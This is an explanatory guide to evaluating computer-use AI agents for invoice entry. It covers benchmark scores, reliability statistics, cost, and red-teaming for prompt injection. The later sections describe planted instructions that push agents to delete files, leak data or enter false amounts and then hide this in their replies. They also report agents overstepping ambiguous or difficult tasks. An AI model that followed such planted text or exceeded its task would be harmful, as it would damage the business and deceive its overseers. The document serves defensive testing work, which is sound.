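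On the current version, OSWorld-Verified, the best agents score well above the human reference of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed the leading agent at 90.2% in August. But the tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes each.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a much harder successor with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

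### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, such as whether a claim shows the right amount. A task counts as fully completed only if the result passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, so an agent that passes most checkpoints in every task can have a high partial score without completing any task. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%.

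OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% on the same benchmark. This is more comparable to Claude's partial score of 54.8% than to the 20.6% of tasks Claude finished. Even that comparison is loose, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark, left out tasks that need the internet, and reported the best result at any effort setting (how much reasoning the model does before it acts).

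More recent results have the same problem. Steel's website tracks published scores and lists the conditions behind each one. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports results on a benchmark that the company helped to build.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who reported it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's own authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
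| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, with its own agent program |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None listed | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None listed | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only, best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, highest effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, highest effort setting |
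| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same setting, with partial scores more than nine points apart. The two scores may come from different releases of the benchmark, because the August release changed both the tasks and the grading. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on the August release, as reported by Vellum, fall between the two listings, at 75.4% partial and 39.6% full. Since one model's score can vary this much, an approver should give little weight to a difference of two or three points between two models.

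The invented company counts an invoice as correct only if every field is right, so it needs to measure full completion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also uses full completion in its chart of the benchmark. Partial credit would overstate the agent's reliability even on a simple form. If the form had ten fields and the agent got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only 0.99^10 = 90.4% of invoices.

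### Why a score does not transfer to a job

A benchmark score is an average over many different tasks. An agent that scores 90% on OSWorld might still fail whenever it has to choose a supplier from the invoice form's dropdown menu. OSWorld also can't test whether the agent follows the company's rules, such as referring new suppliers to a clerk.

Entering an invoice takes a few minutes, which is closer to the length of tasks in the original OSWorld than in OSWorld 2.0, so the low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 are probably too pessimistic for this job. The failures are still relevant, because the agents could operate the software but dropped instructions, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. Completion also fell towards zero on the longest tasks, which is a good reason to start a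 fresh run for each invoice instead of asking the agent to work through all 200 in one session.

The score also depends on the program around the model. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 OSWorld tasks through two programs. At low effort, the model scored 61.8% through a simple program that called OpenAI's API directly and 75.6% through Codex. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% through the simple program and 67.6% through Codex. A company that writes its own agent loop can't assume it will get the developer's result.

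### pass^k

An average also doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. For example, two agents could both have an 80% success rate. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. The two would be almost impossible to tell apart in a single run of a large test.

The difference shows when each agent does every task several times. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k separate runs, averaged over the tasks. Agent A's pass^5 is still 80%, but Agent B's is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

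To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. If an agent gets an invoice right in four runs out of five, the estimate of pass^2 is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too generous on average with so few runs. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks. The number of runs has to be at least k, so five runs per task can't provide an estimate of pass^10.

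Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs. It suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works, but not a company that lets an agent save whatever it produces the first time.

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on another run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on about 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. GPT-5 is now an old model and newer ones may be more consistent, but running each task once would not show whether they are.

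The invented company enters each invoice only once, so its pass mark applies to pass^1, the success rate on single runs. It still needs to know whether its agent is more like A or B. If the agent always fails on credit notes, the company can send those to a clerk, but if it fails on one invoice in five at random, the company can't tell in advance which invoices need checking.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

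Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested randomness, unclear instructions and changes of strategy as possible causes. They ran each task three times under each condition.

Language models choose their words partly at random, and developers can switch off most of this randomness. The researchers did so for three small open models. Two became more reliable, with pass^3 rising from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS. But pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model, and all three still failed tasks they had completed in another run. Setting the agent's overall plan in advance didn't consistently help either.

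The other experiments used larger models. The table gives pass^3 for each one.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
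| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, after the researchers refined the plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Changes that did not affect the task still made Claude significantly less reliable. This matters for software whose appearance changes with every update.

Clearer instructions helped all three models and are the easiest improvement in the table to make. But the researchers consulted the scoring scripts while writing them, so the instructions included what the scripts would check. The invented company can do something similar, because it decides what counts as correct. "Enter the invoice date" is ambiguous when an invoice shows an issue date, a delivery date and a due date. The instruction should specify the issue date and whether the amount includes tax.

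The large gains from retries are harder to reproduce in live work. The researchers used a scoring script to identify failed runs and gave feedback only after those runs. A clerk has no such script for a new invoice. By the time someone notices a mistake, the agent may also have saved a draft.

A plan drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 but made Claude worse at first. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for solving tasks with code caused changes that their feedback system missed. A company that adds such a plan should rerun the same test cases to check whether it helps its own agent.

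The paper uses McNemar's test for comparisons of this kind. The test ignores tasks with the same outcome under both versions and counts the ones that changed. If b tasks improved and c got worse (this c is not the number of successes in pass^k), the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose new instructions fix 20 of the invented company's practice invoices and break 8. The McNemar statistic is 12² / 28, or 5.1. If the new instructions made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Someone should still look at the 8 invoices the agent now gets wrong, since the total would show only a net gain of 12.

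### Other measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the measures cover | How the invented company could test it |
|---|---|---|
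| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Run the same invoices several times |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Add slow saves, a changed layout and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Ask the agent to rate its confidence in each draft, then compare the rating with the score |
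| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows | Count attempts at forbidden actions and grade their severity |

Their formula for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A would score 1, and Agent B 0.36. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

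Each robustness measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that gets 92% of invoices right normally and 69% when saving is slow would score 0.75.

Predictability is most directly useful to the invented company because clerks can review at most a quarter of the invoices, and the agent's confidence ratings could help them choose which. This only works if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. An agent that gives every draft a confidence of 92% and gets 92% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help clerks find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well ratings distinguish successes from failures separately from calibration, as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher rating.

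The overall score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes severe harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The researchers tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks involving the web and files, and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and introduced technical faults. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents handled the technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Newer models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong. The most common rule violation in τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is very similar to the mistakes the invented company fears.

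Neither benchmark involves operating a desktop with mouse and keyboard, so the scores are little evidence of how an agent would handle an invoice form. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of formulas is partly a matter of judgement. But their main recommendation is sound. They want organisations to set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial, and to demand more of an agent whose work nobody reviews. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten might be useful to a clerk who checks every draft, but unacceptable if nobody checks.

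τ-bench also illustrates how a faulty test can mislead. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the scoring key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose markedly once they removed the faulty tasks. The invented company may find similar errors in its own answer key, and a clerk should check every invoice that the agent appears to get wrong.

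### Speed and cost

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost. In cua-speedrun, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks and took about 127 seconds per task, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini cost $0.11. If an invoice took as much work as one of these tasks, processing 200 invoices a week would cost $142 with Astra or $22 with Gemini. Either agent could finish them overnight, in about seven hours.

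Gemini's advantage doesn't extend to longer tasks. On tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra had a partial score of 75.0% at $7.39 per task, while Gemini scored 59.9% at $2.91. Astra took about 15 minutes per task in that test, whereas OpenAI estimated roughly 40 minutes from its own simulation. Speed, like accuracy, depends on the set-up and the choice of tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues also found that lowering an agent's effort level can make it slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 seconds at medium effort. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same on OSWorld at both levels and took about twice as long at medium effort.

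Faster screenshots had a similar effect. The researchers cut the test machine's time per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. Some screenshots arrived before the application had reacted, so Astra had to request new ones. The invented company should therefore test several waiting times before choosing a shorter one.

Astra's time also rose from 127 seconds to 183 when the researchers allowed only one action per reply, but its score did not change. A company can avoid this delay by allowing several actions per reply and checking each one separately.

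These results come from short benchmark tasks, at the prices and speeds of the time, so the company should record the time and cost of its own runs. The researchers advise testing candidates on tasks that resemble the intended work.

### What 276 correct invoices show

The invented company tests its agent on 300 held-out invoices, which it did not use to tune the agent or its instructions. It chose them at random from a year's invoices, so they contain roughly the same mix of scans, credit notes and foreign currencies as live work. The agent gets 276 right, or 92%.

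Another 300 invoices would probably give a slightly different result. The company therefore calculates a lower confidence bound, the lowest true success rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. For 95% confidence, it looks for the true rate p at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of getting 276 or more invoices right:

Σ C(300, i) p^i (1 − p)^(300 − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 276 to 300.

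Solving this in a spreadsheet gives about 89%, which is below the 95% pass mark, so the agent fails if it works unsupervised. However, the pass mark applies after human review, so the agent could still pass if clerks catch enough of its mistakes.

The agent would have had to get at least 292 of the 300 invoices right, or 97.3%, to meet the mark without review. Even a good agent with a true success rate of 97% would make nine mistakes on average and fail slightly more often than it passed. With 1,000 invoices, its chance of passing would be above 90%. A larger sample wouldn't help an agent whose true rate is 92%, because the bound would settle just below 92%.

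The company should also look at where the 24 mistakes fall. Suppose that 30 of the invoices are credit notes, and that 12 of the mistakes are among them. The agent then gets 60% of credit notes right and 95.6% of everything else. The company could reasonably give credit notes to the clerks, but it can't just drop them from the results and say the agent has passed. The lower bound for the other 270 invoices is only about 93%. The company would also have chosen the exclusion after seeing which invoices failed, so it needs fresh held-out invoices to test the narrower job, as it would if it used the 24 mistakes to improve the instructions.

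### Repeated runs are not new cases

The company learns more about how the agent will handle new invoices by running 300 different invoices once each than by running 50 invoices six times each, even though both produce 300 results. Someone may still suggest the smaller set because collecting 300 invoices with reliable answers is tedious.

Suppose the agent gets 46 of the 50 invoices right in all six runs and fails the other four every time. It has succeeded in 276 of 300 runs, the same 92% as before. But the five repeat runs on each invoice add no information about how it would handle a new invoice. The company has evidence from only 50 cases, and the lower bound for 46 out of 50 is about 83%, not 89%. If the results vary between runs, the repeats add some information, but never as much as the same number of new invoices.

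Results on different invoices can also be correlated. If 60 of the 300 invoices came from one supplier with an unusual layout, the agent might get nearly all 60 right or nearly all 60 wrong for the same reason. The calculation above assumes independent cases, so it would overstate how certain the result is.

The company should use different invoices to measure the success rate, and repeated runs on the same invoice to measure how consistent the agent is. It picks 50 of its 300 invoices at random and runs each one five times, with a reset before each run. The agent gets 43 invoices right every time, five right in some runs and two right in none. It succeeds in 230 of the 250 runs, again 92%. Its pass^5, the share of invoices it gets right in all five runs, is 43/50, or 86%. An agent with a 92% chance on every invoice would have a pass^5 of about 66%, so this agent's failures are fairly concentrated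 in a few invoices. The two invoices that always fail may point to a fault that the company can fix or exclude. The other five are more worrying, because a single test run could have missed the problem with any of them.

### The zero-failure rule

The agent took no forbidden action in any of the 300 runs on different invoices. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the agent took a forbidden action with probability p on each invoice, its chance of a clean test would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

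p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

An agent that takes forbidden actions in almost 1% of runs could therefore still produce a perfect result. At 200 invoices a week, that rate could mean about two forbidden actions a week. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the highest plausible rate, which is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs.

The rule applies only to the kinds of invoice in the test, and it doesn't account for an attacker, who can keep changing a planted instruction until it works. The count should include attempts that the accounting program blocked.

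Testing quickly becomes impractical for ruling out rare actions. The invented company handles about 10,400 invoices a year. It would need roughly 31,000 clean runs on different invoices, or three years' worth of its own, to show with 95% confidence that the agent would take a forbidden action no more than about once a year. The company therefore relies on the account's permissions to prevent payments. Where the program offers no suitable permission, for example to stop the agent overwriting a clerk's draft, the company has to decide whether it could accept two such incidents a week.

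## Testing for hijacking and for actions outside the task

The invented company's 300 held-out invoices all came from honest suppliers, so the company still has to try to hijack its own agent by getting it to pursue an attacker's goal instead of the user's. It also needs test cases in which nobody attacks the agent but the task gives it a reason to do more than it is allowed to.

### How to build an attack test

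An attack test needs a normal task, planted content, a harmful goal, and a check on whether the agent reached that goal. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of nine tasks with each of 24 harmful goals, and each pair has four variations, making 864 tests. In a typical test, a user asks the agent to install software by following advice on a forum. An attacker has posted a comment there that mixes genuine installation steps with a harmful command and claims the command is necessary.

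| Part of the test | Forum example | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Install software using advice from a forum | Enter one invoice |
| Planted content | A comment on the forum page | A sentence in the invoice's notes, or in text too faint for a clerk to see |
| Harmful goal | Delete a system folder | Enter a particular false amount, or change another supplier's draft |
| Check | A script inspects the machine after the run | A script compares every draft and supplier record with the correct answers |

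The researchers let the attacker write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a comment, a chat message or a shared file. The tests ran on a virtual machine and copies of websites, so a successful attack harmed nobody.

An agent can fail to reach a harmful goal because it refused or because it lacked the skill, so Liao and colleagues counted attempts separately from successes. When Operator ran without its safety checks, it tried to steal files through a shared drive in 49% of the relevant tests. It never succeeded, but a more capable agent might have.

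The main results are now out of date. In them, 7.6% of the attacks succeeded against Operator with its checks on, and 42.9% succeeded against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. The researchers later tested newer models on 50 of the most effective attacks, starting each task from the beginning instead of on the page with the planted text. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 83% of these attacks, partly because it was good enough at using a computer to find the page and finish what the attacker wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 25 of the 50 attacks, and the other 25 succeeded. These rates are high because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, but they show that a more capable agent isn't necessarily safer.

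If a planted sentence asks for a higher amount and the agent enters a wrong one, the agent may have obeyed the attacker or misread the invoice. The forum tests mostly avoid this ambiguity, but the invented company has to resolve it. It can do so by making the planted sentence request an exact, unusual amount, such as $9,431.07, and by running the same invoice without that sentence.

### What a public competition found

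A larger test let members of the public write the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each participant saw a conversation between a user and an agent, and wrote text for one fixed place in it, such as an email or an advertisement on a web page. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what it had done.

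Only eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. In those eight, attacks succeeded 3.13% of the time overall, 1.1% against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For both models, this is about twice the rate across all 41 scenarios. An approver deciding whether to let an agent operate an accounting program should therefore use the computer-use figure rather than the average.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because participants knew more than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But the rates average over every attempt, including those by beginners, so a skilled attacker could still succeed more often. For a company that expects a persistent attacker, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked is more useful.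 For Opus 4.5, this was 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, even though only one attempt in 200 succeeded.

### Computer-use figures from system cards

Developers also publish the results of their own attack tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate figures for different kinds of work. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

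Results for newer models are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

This is progress, but neither Opus 5 figure is specific to an agent that controls a whole desktop. The Opus 4.6 results show how much the setting can matter, so the invented company can't assume that zero successful attacks in a browser means zero in its Windows program.

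### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each hijacking attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A dishonest supplier who sent the invented company one invoice a week, each containing an attempt, would make 52 attempts in a year and have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

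The formula is a useful warning, but real attempts are not independent. If each attack on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The measured rate was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so most repeated attempts at them fail too.

In an extreme case, an agent always falls for the attack in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario has a 1% chance of success even after 100 attempts, while one who can try every scenario once is certain to succeed. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on what the attacker can vary, and a supplier can change the layout, wording and placement of an instruction with every invoice it sends.

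Attack attempts can also affect one another in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees how the agent responded to one attempt can improve the next. Successful attacks also spread. In the public competition, one template, which described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If such a template became widely known, many companies could be exposed in the same week.

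If the company notices one attempt, it can prevent later ones. For example, if a clerk finds a planted sentence in January, the supplier doesn't get to make the other 50 attempts.

The company should therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from a single-attempt success rate. For each scenario, a tester gets a fixed number of attempts, and the company records whether any of them worked. This resembles pass@k, except that the attacker makes the repeated attempts.

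### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Downloading a list of known attacks and running each one once would save money but probably make the agent look safer than it is, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails, and developers can train their models against public attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. In their own competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

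The researchers' public data could mislead a company about its agent's security. To avoid helping attackers, they responsibly released only 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen, an open model. None of these attacks worked on any of the closed models. A company that ran them on an agent built on Claude or GPT would probably see no successes and might conclude that its agent was secure.

Attacks that beat strong models carry over to other models much better than attacks that beat weak ones. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers offer to run their full set of attacks for others on request, and a company should choose that over using the public sample.

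OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios in which earlier versions of the model had been vulnerable, so the final hijacking rate of 23% measured progress on known weaknesses. The test could not show how Operator would handle an attack that OpenAI had not thought of.

The invented company therefore hires a tester who did not help write the agent's instructions. After each failed attack, the tester sees the screenshots and logs and can rewrite the attack, up to 15 times. This takes several days and costs more than downloading existing attacks, so the tester works only on the few harmful goals that would hurt the company most. The company also holds back some scenarios while it improves the agent's instructions, for the same reason that it held back invoices.

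### When an agent oversteps without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task because the user's request is vague. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 cases, some with a malicious user and some with an honest one. In one case, an honest user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" and pay with the card used last time. The user doesn't say who the product leads are, and the account has several saved cards, so a safe agent would ask before booking.

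The models rarely asked for clarification. In cases where they had to avoid making false assumptions, they behaved safely only 7.35% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved safely in only 5.9% of these cases, compared with 95.8% of the cases with a malicious user. Resisting malicious users is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stop when an honest user's instruction is unclear.

The 7.35% figure comes from deliberately difficult cases, and reviewers removed those that seemed too simple, so it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in offices. The models also called simulated tools instead of operating a screen, and all of them are now old. Another AI model judged the results, although it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of sampled runs where the reviewers agreed with each other. The scores seem to depend heavily on the choice of cases. When Chen and colleagues reran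 ten of the false-assumption cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 60%.

The researchers also tried telling the agents to look for ambiguity and wait for a person to confirm. This helped in some settings, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The invented company can include the same advice in its agent's instructions, but it still has to test the agent on ambiguous invoices. One might come from "Hartley Print" when the accounting program lists both "Hartley Print Ltd" and "Hartley Printing". Another might not state its currency. In each case, the agent should ask for help and not create a new draft, even if it would have guessed correctly.

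Difficult tasks can also lead an agent to act outside its task. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions explicitly prohibited internet access.

The invented company can make the same kind of comparison by running its cases with unknown suppliers twice, once with the instruction "Do not create suppliers" and once without it. If the agent tries to create suppliers only when the instruction is missing, the instruction works, but the company is relying on one sentence to prevent those attempts. That is a good reason to also remove the agent's permission to create suppliers.

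### Testing the safeguards one at a time

If a company tests all its safeguards together and an attack fails, it won't know which one stopped the attack or whether the others work. So the invented company repeats its attacks in the sandbox with only one safeguard switched on at a time.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs | How to see it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Actions the agent's account has no right to take | Set-up time, and more work for clerks | Plant an instruction that needs only permitted actions |
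| Site allowlist | Contact with any address that is not on the list | Maintenance when a legitimate address changes | Send test data out through a site on the list |
| Injection classifier | Planted text that it recognises | False alarms that interrupt honest work | Reword a blocked attack until it gets through |
| Confirmations | Actions that a person notices are wrong | Staff time and delay | Put known errors among the requests and count the approvals |
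| Logs | Nothing at the time, but they help people find and limit damage | Storage of sensitive screenshots, and time to review them | Stage a harmful action and see how long it takes someone to find it |

### Permissions and site allowlists

Limits on the account's permissions still hold when an attacker has fooled the model. Some of the harmful goals that Liao and colleagues tested, such as deleting a folder of security settings, required administrator commands, so an agent using an account without administrator rights could not have carried them out.

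Developers also let customers remove individual mouse and keyboard actions. Google lets them exclude actions such as dragging, and Anthropic lets them disable any of its 17 actions. The invoice agent doesn't need to drag anything, so the company might as well remove that action. But this adds little protection, since an agent can do most kinds of damage with a left click.

Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing the actions its job requires. The public competition used harmful goals of this kind. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to find urgent emails, and a planted message told it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read. The equivalent for the invented company is a draft with an inflated amount, since the agent must be able to enter amounts.

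An allowlist names the sites an agent may contact and blocks all others. A blocklist names only the sites to block, and OpenAI used one to keep Operator off sites that could enable prohibited activities. An agent with one job can use an allowlist, which is stricter. A blocklist is more practical for a general assistant, whose users might want to visit almost any site, but it doesn't block harmful sites that nobody has listed.

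An attacker can still use a permitted site to get data out. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, the attacker tried to send stolen files out through the same kinds of chat, storage and forum sites that the agents used for their normal work. Without its checks, Operator leaked files in about 22% of the tests that used the chat application. An allowlist that included this application would have stopped none of those leaks. The invented company's agent needs only the accounting database, so its allowlist is much shorter, but it could still copy one supplier's details into another supplier's draft. The company's test attacks should include attempts to make the agent do this.

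### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a program that scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. Operator's version, which OpenAI calls a monitor, caught 99% of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%.

A false-alarm rate that low can still create a lot of work. If each invoice takes 20 screenshots, 200 invoices a week produce 4,000 screenshots. At OpenAI's rate, about 13 of them would trigger a false alarm. If each alarm sent a different invoice to a clerk, the alarms would use up about a quarter of the 50 invoices that clerks may review. The company should therefore run the classifier on its honest test invoices as well as on attacks.

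OpenAI had also trained the model to resist injections. On OpenAI's 31 scenarios, the model was susceptible 62% of the time without mitigations, 47% with instructions alone, and 23% in its final version, so instructions alone achieved less than half of the improvement. Staff who reviewed the remaining cases considered only one truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

Independent tests support the monitor, with limits. When Liao and colleagues ran their 50 most effective attacks on Operator from the start of each task, the monitor stopped 30, confirmations stopped three and five succeeded. In the other cases, Operator mostly ignored the planted text or never reached it. Without its checks, Operator allowed 21 attacks, so the result is a large improvement, but it is still well short of the 99% in OpenAI's own test, which used attacks that OpenAI already had.

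Classifiers that customers add themselves may be much weaker. The best one that Liao and colleagues tried on the same 50 attacks detected only 30% of them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agents that type commands instead of operating a screen. Ready-made classifiers still let about 44% of a set of especially effective attacks succeed.

Defensive instructions, which tell the agent to distrust what it reads, worked much better in one study than in the other. In *INFUSE*, they cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although their effect on ordinary work varied between models. In the RedTeamCUA tests, a defensive instruction left the rate near 50% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator without its checks. The studies used different agents and attacks, so neither shows how well an instruction would protect an agent that handles invoices. Adding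 one takes little effort, but the company has to rerun its honest invoices afterwards to check whether the agent has become too cautious to process them.

Developers' systems also respond differently when they detect a planted instruction. Google's optional detector blocks the action, while Anthropic's classifiers steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach doesn't suit some uses, such as work with no human in the loop. An invoice agent that stopped to ask a question at 2 a.m. would wait until morning for an answer. The program running the agent should instead close the form without saving, set the invoice aside for a clerk and start the next one from a clean state.

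### Confirmations and inattentive approval

A confirmation protects the company only if the agent asks at the right moment and the person answering notices the problem. When OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. Operator also refused 94% of tasks that OpenAI considered too risky to attempt, such as banking transactions.

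These tests don't measure how carefully people answer the agent's requests. Liao and colleagues simulated careless users, without human participants, by having Operator proceed as if someone had approved every request. The attack success rate rose from 7.6% to 30.9%, which shows how much of Operator's protection depends on users paying attention. The 7.6% figure favors Operator, because the researchers assumed that a person would block the attack whenever the monitor raised an alarm or the agent asked about a harmful step.

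Real clerks will fall between these extremes, and the invented company can measure where. Over two weeks, it puts 20 wrong drafts among the ones that clerks have to approve. It tells the clerks about the exercise but not which drafts are wrong, and removes any they miss before the finance manager sees them. If the clerks catch 14 of the 20, or 70%, the lower confidence bound is only about 49%, so the company needs more examples before relying on the 70%. If the agent asked about 92% of harmful actions and the clerks caught 70% of those, confirmations would stop 64% of harmful actions (0.92 × 0.70). An attack that avoids triggering the question, as the leak from Operator did in 2025, would lower this further.

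Careful approval is easier when the program asks for it less often. The program could ask only when an amount exceeds $5,000 or is far above what the supplier usually charges, instead of before every draft. It should also show the original invoice beside the completed form. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the invoice, because an attacker who has misled the agent may have influenced the explanation too.

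Google's sample instruction has the agent fill in the whole form and then ask before the final, irreversible click. This is sensible because the person sees exactly what the agent is about to submit. But in Google's sample code, the function that handles confirmations prints the reason for the request and immediately returns "CONTINUE". The function is a placeholder for the customer to replace. If a programmer copied it unchanged, it would approve every action automatically, and the agent would run in the same condition as the careless version of Operator.

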